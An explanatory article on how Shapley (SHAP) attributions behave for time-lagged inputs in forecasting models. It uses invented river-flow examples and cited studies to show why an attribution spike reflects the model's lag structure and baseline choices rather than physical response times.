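# Shapley explanations of time-lagged inputs: what the timing of a spike shows

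## Lagged features and Shapley values

A Shapley value is a share of credit, calculated by a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the payoff of a cooperative game among its players. Machine learning researchers later applied the rule to predictions by treating a model's inputs as the players. Each input receives a share of one prediction, called its attribution. The first such use dates to 2010, according to *shapr* (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025). The approach spread after *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) named it SHAP, which now refers to a family of methods that compute or approximate Shapley values for model predictions.

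Many of the models that analysts explain with Shapley values are forecasting models, which often take past values as inputs. A model of river flow may have one input for yesterday's rain and another for rain the day before. Each is a lagged feature, an input that holds a variable's value from a fixed number of time steps before the forecast date. On a daily plot, the attribution to yesterday's rain can stay near zero for weeks and then spike for a single day. Whether that spike is evidence that the river responds to rain after one day depends on what "one-day lag" means, and the term has at least three meanings.

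### From a daily series to a table

XGBoost, a library that makes predictions by combining many small decision trees, treats every input as a separate variable and ignores the order of events. Bertoli, Schröter and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Hybrid Machine Learning Framework for Improved Short-Term Peak-Flow Forecasting* that the modeller must therefore include past values as inputs. For a series $x_t$, the lagged feature of order $l$ is $x_{t-l}$.

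An invented river has one rain gauge and one flow gauge, each giving one value a day. From 1 to 6 June, rainfall is 0, 0, 20, 0, 0 and 0 millimetres, and flow is 10, 10, 14, 26, 18 and 13 cubic metres per second. The storm on 3 June raises the flow slightly that day and brings it to its peak on 4 June. To build the table, the modeller makes two copies of each series and shifts one down by one row for lag 1 and the other by two rows for lag 2.

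| Forecast date (invented data) | Rain, lag 1 (mm) | Rain, lag 2 (mm) | Flow, lag 1 (m³/s) | Flow on the forecast date (m³/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June | 0 | 0 | 10 | 14 |
| 4 June | 20 | 0 | 14 | 26 |
| 5 June | 0 | 20 | 26 | 18 |
| 6 June | 0 | 0 | 18 | 13 |

Each row belongs to a forecast date, the date whose outcome the model predicts. Each value under a lag heading also has an input date, the date it was measured. The 20 millimetres in the row for 4 June have the input date 3 June. The same measurement appears again one row down and one column to the right, so the values from one storm lie along a diagonal. The first two days of June have no row because their lag 2 values would come from before the record began. *Lagged features for time series forecasting*, a tutorial for the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, notes the same gap at the top of its table of bicycle rentals.

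A lag of 1 means one row, so its duration depends on the data. The bicycle table has hourly rows, so its one-day lag is a shift of 24 rows. In the river data of Bertoli and colleagues, one step is six hours. Software also differs in where it starts counting. *Explaining Forecasting Models with SHAP*, a guide to the Python forecasting library Darts, explains forecasts of Zurich's electricity consumption for the next 24 hours. It numbers the inputs back from the first predicted hour, so the input labelled −13 is 24 hours before the twelfth predicted hour. In the invented example, the forecast is always for one day ahead, and every lag is counted back from the forecast date.

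### Three meanings of "one-day lag"

The lag in a column's name is the number of time steps by which the modeller shifted the series. "Rain, lag 1" holds the rain of 3 June in the row for 4 June, and it would hold the same value if the river took a week to respond or did not respond at all. The lags chosen for a model may not match each river's response time. Bertoli and colleagues point out that the number of relevant lags depends on how quickly a watershed responds to rain. With 857 catchments to model, however, they calibrated the lags on three and used the same settings for all of them, with four steps for rainfall and three for discharge.

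The physical delay is the time between a change in the driver and the resulting change in the outcome. Hydrologists measure it from storm records and define it in more than one way. *Estimating lag to peak between rainfall and peak streamflow* (2018), a study of small basins in Maine, measures from the centre of volume of a storm's excess rainfall, roughly the part that runs off, to the peak of the flow. The US Geological Survey, in *Estimating basin lagtime and hydrograph-timing indexes used to characterize stormflows* (2012), measures to the centroid of the runoff instead. Rivers usually fall more slowly than they rise, so the centroid tends to come after the peak, which makes the delay longer for the same storm. The delay also varies between storms in the same basin, and the Maine study estimates it partly from the heaviest 15 minutes of rain in each storm. The invented river begins to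 rise on the day of the storm and peaks the next day.

The remaining meaning concerns the trained model. A model's use of a lag is how its output changes when someone changes the value at that lag and holds the other inputs fixed. Suppose that training on a long invented record yielded this formula:

$$\text{predicted flow} = (5 + 0.5 \times \text{flow, lag 1}) \times \left(1 + \frac{\text{rain, lag 1}}{20}\right)$$

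The formula predicts flows of 10, 24, 18 and 14 for the four forecast dates, against observed flows of 14, 26, 18 and 13. Raising yesterday's rain from 0 to 20 millimetres doubles the prediction. Changing the rain from two days ago does not affect the prediction, because the formula does not include it. Another algorithm might have produced a formula that includes lag 2, without any change in when the water arrived.

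The three meanings agree fairly well in the invented example, and an analyst may hope they also agree in a real basin. In *Multi-scale effects of soil and water conservation on runoff and sediment transport*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest, an average over many decision trees, on daily records from the Sanchuan River basin in China between 1960 and 2019. Its eight inputs included rain on the same day and on each of the three days before. The mean size of the attribution was 3.996 for rain one day earlier (lag 1) and 1.048 for same-day rain. Ding and colleagues present this as a lag effect in the basin and infer that soil moisture from earlier rain plays a crucial role in forming runoff. They may well be right about the Sanchuan, but the two numbers describe the forest, which accounted for about 55% of the variance in its test data. The forest predicted the percentage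 by which each day's runoff fell short of a 1960s average, not flow itself, although the paper gives the attributions in cubic metres per second.

*Data-intelligence-driven flood forecasting and early warning in a small river basin* (2026) interprets its attributions more cautiously. The attributions were largest at the two most recent lags, which the paper calls consistent with the short path from the headwaters to the outlet, described separately in the study. Slater, Blougouras and colleagues (2025) caution more generally in *Challenges and opportunities of ML and explainable AI in large-sample hydrology* that such methods explain a model's representation of physical reality, not the reality itself.

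When the attribution to a lagged feature spikes on some date, does that date show when the input occurred, how long the delay in the river is, or which lag the model uses? To answer this, we have to start from the arithmetic that produces the attribution.

### The Shapley value by hand

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, introduce the idea with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. To find what one employee contributes, compare the profit with and without that person for every possible group of colleagues, and take a weighted average of the differences. For a model with $m$ inputs, let $M$ be the set of all inputs and let $v(S)$ be the prediction when only the inputs in the group $S$ are known. The Shapley value of input $j$ is

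$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq M \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is what input $j$ adds to the group $S$. The fraction in front of it is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $j$ in a random order (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). The Shapley value is therefore the average amount an input adds over all orders in which the inputs can be revealed.

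The invented formula has two inputs, which leaves only two orders. It cannot run with a number missing, so an input that is not yet known needs a stand-in. Let the stand-ins come from an ordinary dry day, with no rain and a flow of 10. For the forecast date 4 June the actual inputs are 20 millimetres of rain and a flow of 14, and the four possible groups give these predictions:

| Inputs revealed (invented data) | Rain, lag 1 | Flow, lag 1 | Prediction |
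|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Rain only | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Flow only | 0 | 14 | 12 |
| Both | 20 | 14 | 24 |

With rain revealed first, rain adds 10 and flow then adds 4. With flow revealed first, flow adds 2 and rain then adds 12. Both orders count equally, so

$$\phi_{\text{rain}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(20-10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(24-12) = 11, \qquad \phi_{\text{flow}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(12-10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(24-20) = 3.$$

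The order matters here because the formula multiplies its inputs, so the same rain adds more to a river that is already high. In a linear model with independent inputs, every order gives the same attribution. Lundberg and Lee show that this attribution is the input's weight times the difference between its value and its average, $w_j(x_j - E[x_j])$.

Shapley proved that averaging over orders is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never changes the result gets nothing, and when two games are added together, so are the shares. The proof takes $v$ as given, however. The rules of a game fix what each group of players can win, but someone has to decide what a model's prediction with missing inputs means.

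### The baseline and the background data

The attributions of 11 and 3 sum to 14, which is the prediction of 24 minus the 10 that the formula gives when neither input is known. That starting value is the baseline, and the rule holds for any number of inputs:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} \phi_j = f(x) - \phi_0$$

where $f(x)$ is the prediction and $\phi_0$ the baseline. Lundberg and Lee call the property local accuracy. An attribution is thus always a share of a difference, in the same unit as the prediction. The 11 means that yesterday's rain accounts for 11 of the 14 cubic metres per second by which the forecast for 4 June exceeds the forecast for a dry day.

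The shares depend on what the prediction is compared with. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model whose inputs include a person's sex, and they compare each person with a row of zeros. Being male receives an attribution of 0 if men are coded as 0 and −10 if men are coded as 1, although the two models make identical predictions. For the invented river, a row of zeros would mean comparing 4 June with a dry riverbed.

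Analysts therefore usually replace the single stand-in day with background data, a reference sample that defines the baseline and supplies values for absent inputs. Darts uses the training data unless the user provides another series. Suppose the background holds two days, the dry one from before and one with 20 millimetres of rain and a flow of 10. The baseline is now the average of their forecasts, 10 and 20, or 15. Revealing only the rain gives 20, revealing only the flow gives 18 on average, and revealing both still gives 24. The attribution to yesterday's rain halves from 11 to 5.5 and the attribution to flow rises from 3 to 3.5, even though the storm, the model and the forecast are unchanged.

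Chen and colleagues stress that replacing an absent input intervenes on a number entering the model, not on the quantity in the world that the number represents. Replacing the rainfall value for 3 June therefore doesn't test what the river would have done without that day's rain.

### The SHAP algorithms

A model with $m$ inputs has $2^m$ groups of inputs, so thirty daily lags of rain alone would require more than a billion. Practical methods avoid evaluating every group. KernelSHAP, which works with any model, estimates the Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear regression to the predictions for a sample of groups. TreeSHAP, which Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) describe in *Explainable AI for Trees*, uses the branching structure of decision trees to compute the values exactly in a manageable time. DeepSHAP approximates them for neural networks by passing contributions backwards,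 layer by layer, from the output to the inputs.

Marginal (or interventional) Shapley values fill in the absent inputs from the background data regardless of the inputs that are present, as in the calculation above. Conditional (or observational) Shapley values fill them in with values that are likely given the inputs that are present.

Jullum and colleagues find that almost all available packages compute only the marginal version. In 2019, TreeSHAP's default setting was meant to estimate conditional expectations from the paths through the trees, but *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases default to the marginal version. A published plot labeled "SHAP values" may therefore show either the marginal or the conditional version. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree in general only when the inputs are independent, unlike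 yesterday's rain and yesterday's flow.

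## How a one-day lag produces a spike

### The linear case

In a linear model, the attribution to a lagged feature is a single product. Write the forecast for date $t$ as

$$f(t) = b + \sum_{l} \beta_l\, x_{t-l}$$

where $b$ is a constant and $\beta_l$ is the coefficient of lag $l$. Until yesterday's value is revealed, its mean in the background data, $\bar{x}$, stands in for it. Revealing the value changes the forecast by $\beta_1(x_{t-1}-\bar{x})$. The other terms of the sum stay as they were, so the change is the same whichever inputs came first, and averaging over all orders leaves it unaltered:

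$$\phi_1(t) = \beta_1\,(x_{t-1} - \bar{x})$$

This is Lundberg and Lee's formula for a linear model, applied to a lagged input. It holds for marginal Shapley values even when the lags are correlated, because the values that replace the unrevealed inputs do not depend on the revealed ones.

Suppose the invented river now has a linear model in which each extra millimetre of yesterday's rain adds 0.4 cubic metres per second to the forecast. Rain averages 5 millimetres a day, 60 millimetres fall on 10 March, and the days around it are dry. For the forecast date 11 March, the attribution to yesterday's rain is 0.4 × (60 − 5) = +22. For the other dates, it is 0.4 × (0 − 5) = −2. On a plot by forecast date, the attribution stays at −2, rises to +22 on 11 March and returns to −2 on 12 March.

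The curve is the rainfall record with its mean subtracted, multiplied by 0.4 and moved one day to the right. It is sharp because the rain was brief. Air temperature changes more gradually, so the same coefficient would give a smoother curve. The date of the peak follows from the date of the storm and the lag of the column. A coefficient of 0.01 would also put the peak on 11 March, at +0.55, and the two spikes would look alike if each plot's vertical axis were scaled to fit its data. The peak would also fall on 11 March if the river took four days to respond, as long as training gave yesterday's rain a positive coefficient, so the date of the peak does not show how quickly the river responds.

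*Feature Importance for Time Series Data* (Villani, Lockhart and Magazzeni, 2022) proves the same formula for autoregressive models, which predict a series from its own past values. It extends the formula to vector models, in which several series predict one another and outside drivers such as rain can be included. The coefficient then comes from the matrix that links the input to the output. The derivation for moving-average models, which predict from past forecast errors, is less secure. It replaces each error with the difference between two neighbouring values, which is correct only if each past forecast repeated the previous value of the series. The result for an outside driver does not need this step.

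A check on a linear forecaster trained on real data agrees with the algebra. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova et al., 2026) treats each variable at each lag as a separate input and replaces absent inputs with their training means. It divides the squared error of a forecast among the inputs, instead of the forecast itself, and squaring makes the lags of a linear model interact in pairs. The paper proves that averaging the results from one order of revealing the inputs and its reverse then gives exact values. For DLinear, which adds a linear forecast of the trend to a linear forecast of the remainder, this shortcut matched a much larger sample of orders to numerical precision. However, a spike in these attributions has a different meaning, because an input's share is positive if it reduced the error and negative if it increased it. If the rain of 10 March had raised the forecast and the river had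 stayed at its usual level, the spike on 11 March would point downwards.

### Several lags at once

In a model with several lags, one storm affects the forecasts for several dates. Suppose the invented model uses rain at lags 0 to 3, with coefficients of 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Lag 0 is the rain on the forecast date, which a forecaster would have to take from a weather forecast.

| Forecast date (invented data) | Rain that day (mm) | Lag 0 | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 3 | Sum of attributions (m³/s) |
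|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 0 | −0.5 | −2 | −1 | −0.5 | −4 |
| 10 March | 60 | +5.5 | −2 | −1 | −0.5 | +2 |
| 11 March | 0 | −0.5 | +22 | −1 | −0.5 | +20 |
| 12 March | 0 | −0.5 | −2 | +11 | −0.5 | +8 |
| 13 March | 0 | −0.5 | −2 | −1 | +5.5 | +2 |
| 14 March | 0 | −0.5 | −2 | −1 | −0.5 | −4 |

The attributions to the 60 millimetres lie along the diagonal, as the measurement itself did in the table of inputs. When all four days in the window are dry, the sum is −4. Measured from that level, the storm adds 6, 24, 12 and 6 on successive dates, which is 60 times each coefficient in turn. This is the model's impulse response to the storm, meaning the sequence of changes in an output after a single brief change in an input. (If the model also takes past river flow as an input, some of the storm's effect reaches later forecasts through that column.)

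After an isolated storm, the summed curve peaks at the lag with the largest coefficient. The lag 1 column alone cannot show which lag that is, because each column spikes on the date set by its lag, whatever the size of its coefficient. When rain falls on successive days, the sum may peak at a different lag. If another 60 millimetres fell on 11 March, the sums from 10 to 14 March would be +2, +26, +32, +14 and +2. The peak would move to 12 March, two days after the rain began, although lag 1 would still have the largest coefficient.

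Adding up the contributions of a variable's lags is common. *Learning from mistakes*, which trains models to predict the errors of hydrological models, combines the contributions of lagged versions of a variable, such as the air temperature of previous days, to show its overall impact. *Event-Based Early Warning of Vineyard Disease Risk from Environmental Time Series* (2026) sums absolute values instead, grouped by variable type and by lag interval. In the invented table, the absolute values add up to 24 instead of 20 for 11 March, and to 4 instead of −4 for a dry day, so the totals no longer show the direction of the effect. Groups with more columns also tend to have larger totals. To correct for this, the vineyard study divides each variable type's share of the attribution by its share of the columns.

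### Rolling totals

Modellers often combine several lags into one input, such as the total rainfall of the past three days. Suppose the invented model has only this input, with a coefficient of 0.2, and the average three-day total is 15 millimetres. The storm of 10 March is in the window for the forecasts for 11, 12 and 13 March, so the attribution on each of those dates is 0.2 × (60 − 15) = +9. On 14 March the attribution drops to 0.2 × (0 − 15) = −3.

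On a plot, this looks like a response that holds steady for three days and then stops. The drop comes on 14 March because the storm has left the three-day window. That day is as dry as the three before it, and the river need not have changed. With a five-day total, the drop would come on 16 March. A rolling total forces the lags within it to share one coefficient, so the model cannot represent a flow that recedes gradually, and the window length the modeller chose sets the length of the plateau.

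Yang and Chui (2021), in *Modeling and interpreting hydrological responses of sustainable urban drainage systems*, use such totals with real rainfall. They trained XGBoost models to predict the runoff from two drainage sites in Ohio every ten minutes. The most recent time steps each have a column of their own, and older rain enters as totals over longer and longer intervals. To recover a value for each time step, they divide a total's attribution in proportion to the rain that fell at each step:

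$$\tau_k = \frac{p_{t-k}}{d}\,\phi_D$$

where $p_{t-k}$ is the rain $k$ steps back, $d$ is the total over the interval and $\phi_D$ is the attribution to that total. In the invented example, the rule assigns the whole +9 to 10 March, the only wet day in the window. Had 30 millimetres fallen on each of two days, they would receive 4.5 each, regardless of which was more recent. The division thus puts a time on each portion of the attribution, but within an interval the times come from the rain gauge and not from anything the model learned about age. For a window without rain the rule has no answer, because $d$ is zero, and the −3 belongs to no particular day.

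### Thresholds in tree models

Decision trees can turn a small change in an input into a large change in its attribution. Each split in a tree compares an input with a threshold and sends values on either side to different branches. Suppose a hypothetical tree has one split, at 40 millimetres of rain yesterday, and adds nothing to the forecast below that threshold and 10 cubic metres per second above it. If 2% of the days in the background data lie above the threshold, the baseline is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2. Yesterday's rain has an attribution of −0.2 below the threshold and +9.8 above it.

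The storm of 10 March produces a spike of +9.8 on 11 March. A storm of 41 or 200 millimetres would produce the same spike, and one of 39 millimetres would produce none. Several days of almost equal rain can also produce a one-day spike. If 38, 41 and 39 millimetres fell on three successive days, the attribution would be −0.2, +9.8 and −0.2. An analyst who looks only at the attribution might search for an unusual event on the middle day, when that day stands out only because the split lies between 39 and 41 millimetres.

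Practical tree models contain many trees, and XGBoost adds their outputs. Its attributions are likewise the sums of the attributions from each tree. Suppose a second invented tree outputs 0 below 20 millimetres of rain and 4 above, and that 5% of the background lies above this split. The combined attribution is −0.4 for rain below 20 millimetres, +3.6 between 20 and 40, and +13.6 above 40. With hundreds of trees and scattered thresholds, the steps can come close to a smooth curve, but a visible step remains where many trees split near the same value.

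Real models do show steps. *Elucidating the Grey Atmosphere* (Bard, Murphy and Halford, 2025) studied a random forest that predicts the density of the thermosphere, a layer of the upper atmosphere, at a height of 400 kilometres. Its inputs are solar irradiance in four wavelength bands, two indices of magnetic disturbance, and the latitude and local time of the satellite that measured the density. The most influential input was irradiance at 43 nanometres. Across 4,000 randomly chosen events, half of them from magnetic storms, the attribution to this input generally rose with irradiance, but it also jumped at certain irradiance values.

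Bard and colleagues say the reason for the jumps is unknown. Splits shared by many of the trees are an obvious candidate, and comparing the jumps with the forest's split points would test this directly. Pairwise interactions with other inputs are a less likely source, because the analysis had already separated them from the input's main effect, where the jumps appear. The study lists no lagged inputs, so it is evidence that a tree model's attributions can jump, but not that a lag causes the jumps. With a lagged input, the same kind of jump would appear on the plot one lag after the input crossed the split point.

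### What changes the height of a spike

In a linear model, changing the background data shifts the whole curve up or down without changing its shape. If the background came from a wet season with an average of 20 millimetres of rain a day, the attribution for 11 March would fall from +22 to +16 and the dry days would fall from −2 to −8, so the spike would still be 24 above the dry days. Villani and colleagues replace absent inputs with zeros in their experiments, which for the invented storm would give +24 on 11 March and 0 on the dry days. The same is true of the single-split tree. If 20% of the background lay above 40 millimetres, its two levels would be −2 and +8, still 10 apart.

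When inputs interact, the height of the spike also depends on the other inputs. In the invented formula for the June storm, 20 millimetres of rain doubles the forecast. That rain had an attribution of 11, measured from a dry day with a flow of 10, when yesterday's flow was 14. If yesterday's flow had been 30, the same rain would have added 10 when revealed before the flow and 20 when revealed after it, which average to an attribution of 15. Two identical storms can therefore produce spikes of different heights on the same plot, with the same model and lag.

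The background now affects the height of the spike. In this example, the forecast for 4 June still has 20 millimetres of rain and a flow of 14, but the stand-in day has a flow of 30 and still no rain. Revealing the rain first adds 20, because the stand-in river is high, and revealing it after the flow adds 12. The attribution to rain rises from 11 to 16, although only the stand-in value for flow has changed. A dry day's attribution to rain stays at zero under either background, so the spike grows relative to dry days rather than every attribution shifting by the same amount.

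Naviglio and Lillo (2026), in *Explainable Deep Learning for Price—Trade Dynamics*, trained a neural network to predict the next price change and the next trade's signed volume (positive for a buyer's trade, negative for a seller's) from past values of the same two series. A lag of 1 means one trade earlier, regardless of the time between trades. The most recent lags had the largest Shapley contributions. Past buying pushed the prediction up and past selling pushed it down, but the effect levelled off for large trades, so doubling a trade's size less than doubles the spike. The effect also depended on the last price change. If the last trade had left the price unchanged, the network predicted that prices would move in the direction of past orders. If the price had moved, the effect weakened or reversed. A linear model of the same data would miss this dependence because it would give each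 lag one fixed coefficient.

Bard and colleagues report similar interactions between irradiance and local time. When irradiance was high, its attribution was larger on the day side of the Earth, and in a quiet event with low irradiance it was larger on the night side. They also use attributions to propose defining a magnetic storm by a threshold of about −60 nanotesla on the SYM-H index, which becomes more negative as a disturbance grows. Around that value, the average attribution to SYM-H overtakes that to the 43-nanometre band. But both averages are measured from a baseline, so background data with more storms could move the crossing point without any change in the atmosphere.

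### Plotting by forecast date or by input date

In the invented example, a plot can place the +22 attribution at 10 March, when the gauge recorded the input value, or at 11 March, the day whose flow the model used that value to predict.

Plots by forecast date show each attribution at the date of the prediction it helps explain. In *Forecasting COVID-19 spreading through an ensemble of classical and machine learning models*, a study of Spain, a positive value for an input on a given day means that the input pushed up the prediction for that day. If the input is a lagged feature, the measurement behind that attribution comes from an earlier day. A reader who overlooks the lag may look for rain on 11 March and find none.

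Plots by input date come in two forms. One shows the attributions for a single forecast on the days the inputs were measured. For the forecast of 11 March, the four-lag model gives −0.5 to the rain of 8 March, −1 to 9 March, +22 to 10 March and −0.5 to 11 March. The other form adds up each measurement's contributions to all forecasts. Villani and colleagues call this event detection and expect the total to spike when an event strongly affects several predictions. The rain of 10 March contributes 5.5, 22, 11 and 5.5 to four successive forecasts, so the total is +44 on 10 March and −4 on each of the dry days. The spike is now on the day of the storm, and the plot no longer shows the lag. Opposite effects can also cancel in the total. If the rain lowered one forecast by 10 and raised the next by 10, its total would be zero.

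*Opening the Black Box of the Radiation Belt Machine Learning Model* (Ma, Bortnik and colleagues, 2022) uses both kinds of date. It explains a neural network that predicts the flux of electrons at different distances from the Earth in the outer radiation belt, a zone of energetic electrons trapped by the Earth's magnetic field. The network's inputs include the last 18 days of solar wind pressure, solar wind speed, SYM-H and AL, another index of magnetic disturbance. Each series consists of 216 two-hour averages. The study computes the attributions with DeepSHAP, using about 100,000 training samples as the background.

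For the magnetic storm of March 2013, Ma and colleagues chose four output times and coloured each input value by its attribution, plotted at the time the value was measured. At 00:00 on 17 March, before the storm, all four input series had attributions close to zero. At noon that day, the flux had dropped sharply in the outer part of the belt. The recent rise in pressure and fall in SYM-H lowered the prediction there, while AL raised it. By 00:00 on 19 March, the contribution of pressure was again close to zero.

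Another of their plots adds up each series' attributions over the whole 18-day window and places the sum at the output time. In the outer belt, the curve for pressure dips around noon on 17 March and then returns to zero. The dip shows when pressure values lowered the model's predictions. To find when the pressure itself rose, a reader needs the first plot. The pressure rise and the drop in flux were only hours apart in this storm, so confusing the two plots would cause a small error in the timing of the pressure rise.

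The error would be larger for AL. In *Machine Learning Interpretability of Outer Radiation Belt Enhancement & Depletion Events*, Ma, Bortnik and colleagues (2023) return to the same storm and find that AL peaks between about 06:00 and 23:00 on 17 March contributed most to the high flux predicted for 00:00 on 19 March. Plotted by forecast date, this contribution appears about 25 to 42 hours after the AL peaks.

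The follow-up also shows how the credit for one event changes from forecast to forecast. It aligns 26 events by their peak in solar wind pressure, 19 in which the flux grew and 7 in which it declined, and explains the predictions for 5 hours, one day and two days after that peak. In the events with growing flux, the pressure peak was the main negative contribution to the 5-hour prediction in the outer belt. One day after the peak, pressure made some positive contribution closer to the Earth, and the AL peaks that followed the pressure peak had become the largest positive contribution. In the declining events, long quiet stretches of AL had negative attributions, which Ma and colleagues explain by the absence of the disturbances that would have rebuilt the flux. These stretches resemble the invented dry days at −2, since an input that stays on the inactive side of its average can lower a prediction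 without any event.

They also examined measured flux in a larger set of 71 events. At one distance from the Earth, the flux two days after the pressure peak had a correlation of 0.84 with the average strength of AL over those two days. This comparison is better evidence about the belt itself because it does not rely on the network's attributions, but a two-day average does not isolate a delay.

Yang and Chui plot predicted runoff by forecast time and divide it by when the rain fell: in the past hour, the hour before that, and so on. At the smaller site, a commercial building and car park with a rain garden, most of the predicted runoff came from rain less than an hour old, in both large and small storms. A constant amount of runoff, the baseline, was not attributed to any rain. Some rain made a negative contribution, which Yang and Chui call physically impossible. They suggest that rainfall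 may stand in for unmeasured variables such as evaporation, but negative values are also to be expected from a method that measures every contribution relative to an average.

Neither Yang and Chui nor Ma and colleagues trace a spike on a particular date to a one-day shift in an input, as is possible for the storm of 10 March. But Yang and Chui do infer response times from the attributions. Rain from 10 minutes earlier mattered most at the car park, and rain from 40 minutes earlier mattered most at a residential catchment about 800 times as large. That order is plausible, because water takes longer to cross a larger area. The actual response times were unknown, so they could check only which site should be slower, not whether either time was right.

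## How neighbouring lags share credit

A river's flow on one day usually resembles its flow the day before. Because of this autocorrelation, the correlation of a series with its own earlier values, neighbouring lagged features carry much of the same information. Marginal and conditional Shapley values treat this overlap differently, so they can assign credit for the same event to different dates.

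### A model that uses one of two lags

Suppose a model forecasts the river's flow from yesterday's flow, $x_1$ (lag 1), and ignores the flow two days ago, $x_2$ (lag 2), which is also in the table of inputs. The model is $f = b\,x_1$. The two inputs follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $r$. Both are measured in standard deviations from the average, so the model's baseline is 0.

| Inputs revealed | Marginal prediction | Conditional prediction |
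|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0$ | $0$ |
| Lag 1 only | $b\,x_1$ | $b\,x_1$ |
| Lag 2 only | $0$ | $b\,r\,x_2$ |
| Both | $b\,x_1$ | $b\,x_1$ |

The two versions differ only when lag 2 is known and lag 1 is not. The marginal prediction then stays at 0, while the conditional version expects lag 1 to be $r\,x_2$, its average for normal variables once lag 2 is known. Averaging over the two orders gives the marginal values

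$$\phi_1 = b\,x_1, \qquad \phi_2 = 0$$

and the conditional values

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,b\,x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(b\,x_1 - b\,r\,x_2) = b\,x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,b\,r\,x_2, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,b\,r\,x_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(b\,x_1 - b\,x_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,b\,r\,x_2.$$

The marginal result follows the same linear formula, with a coefficient of zero for lag 2. The conditional result gives lag 2 credit even though the model doesn't use it.

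Now let $b = 1$ and $r = 0.8$, and suppose the flow is 3 standard deviations above average on 10 March and average on all other days.

| Forecast date (invented data) | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Forecast | Marginal, lag 1 | Marginal, lag 2 | Conditional, lag 1 | Conditional, lag 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | 3 | 0 | 3 | +3 | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| 12 March | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.2 | +1.2 |
| 13 March | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

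On 12 March the forecast is back at its baseline, yet the conditional values are +1.2 for lag 2 and −1.2 for lag 1. Revealing lag 2 first raises the expected forecast by 2.4, because a flow of 3 two days ago suggests a flow of 2.4 yesterday. Revealing that yesterday's flow was average then lowers the expected forecast by 2.4. If lag 1 is revealed first, neither step changes the forecast. Each lag's attribution is the average of its changes across the two orders. An analyst who plots only the lag 2 values sees a spike two days after the event and could easily mistake it for a two-day response.

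Such an abrupt return to average is rare when $r$ is 0.8, and in a real record it might be a gauge fault. After a flow of 3, the next day's flow averages 2.4 with a standard deviation of 0.6, so a value of 0 is four standard deviations below that average. If the flow falls from 3 to 2.4 and then to 1.92, the forecast for 12 March is 2.4, and the conditional version gives each lag 1.2. For 13 March it gives each lag 0.96. The unused lag therefore receives half the credit during a typical recession.

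Adding more columns that the model does not use makes a spike show up in the attributions for more days. With a column for the flow three days ago, lags 1 and 3 have a correlation of 0.64 if earlier flow affects each day's flow only through the day before. In the example with the isolated value, the conditional attributions for 13 March were zero. With the new column, they are +0.64 for lag 3 and −0.32 for each of lags 1 and 2. The model and its forecast do not change.

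### Revealing the earlier lag first

An ordinary Shapley value gives equal weight to every order, including those that reveal yesterday's flow before the flow of the day before. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, allow unequal weights:

$$\phi_j^{(w)} = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(S_{\pi,j} \cup \{j\}) - v(S_{\pi,j})\bigr]$$

Here $\pi$ is an order for revealing the inputs, $S_{\pi,j}$ is the set of inputs that come before input $j$ in $\pi$, and the weights $w(\pi)$ add up to 1. Three of Shapley's four conditions still hold, but interchangeable inputs no longer have to receive equal shares.

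Frye and colleagues propose admitting only orders that place known causes before their effects, which favours root causes. Reversing the rule favours immediate causes. They assume conditional values in both cases. If the earlier lag always comes first, the invented model gives

$$\phi_2 = b\,r\,x_2, \qquad \phi_1 = b\,(x_1 - r\,x_2).$$

Lag 2 now receives all of $b\,r\,x_2$ instead of half, so the attributions for 12 March are +2.4 and −2.4. If lag 1 always comes first, it gets $b\,x_1$ and lag 2 gets nothing, as in the marginal version.

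The earlier-first values show how the expected forecast changed as each measurement came in. The term $r\,x_2$ is the part of yesterday's flow that was predictable a day earlier, and $x_1 - r\,x_2$ is the surprise. These values could interest someone who issues daily updates, but they do not show which column the model uses.

The choice of order needs a causal reason. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight inputs. That order is easy to defend, since education, for example, cannot change a person's age. Sex received a fairly small share of the credit under equal weighting and the largest share under the causal order, because it predicts later inputs such as marital status, occupation and working hours. For daily rain, we know the order in time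 but may not know the causal order. Monday's rain does not cause Tuesday's rain if both come from the same weather system, and revealing Monday first would credit it with part of the effect of Tuesday's rain.

The name "asymmetric Shapley values" also covers a calculation that sets absent inputs to a baseline value instead of drawing likely values for them. AWS's *Asymmetric Shapley Values*, a documentation page for Amazon's cloud tool SageMaker Clarify, describes this calculation, which explains forecasts by revealing the inputs in chronological or reverse order. For the invented model, lag 2 would get zero in either order because changing it never changes the output. The order affects these attributions only when the model's inputs interact.

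### Explaining the model or the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for marginal Shapley values with a smaller example. Two inputs are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability, and the model returns the first. Conditional Shapley values give the unused second input an attribution of +0.25 or −0.25, while marginal values give it zero.

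Their causal argument concerns the numbers that enter the program, not the features they represent. A person can change one of those numbers and leave the others alone, even if the corresponding features always move together. The marginal version averages the effect of that change on the output, and calculating it requires no knowledge of how the features influence one another. The argument is strong in the case of lagged features because it matches the definition of a model's use of a lag, which holds the other inputs fixed.

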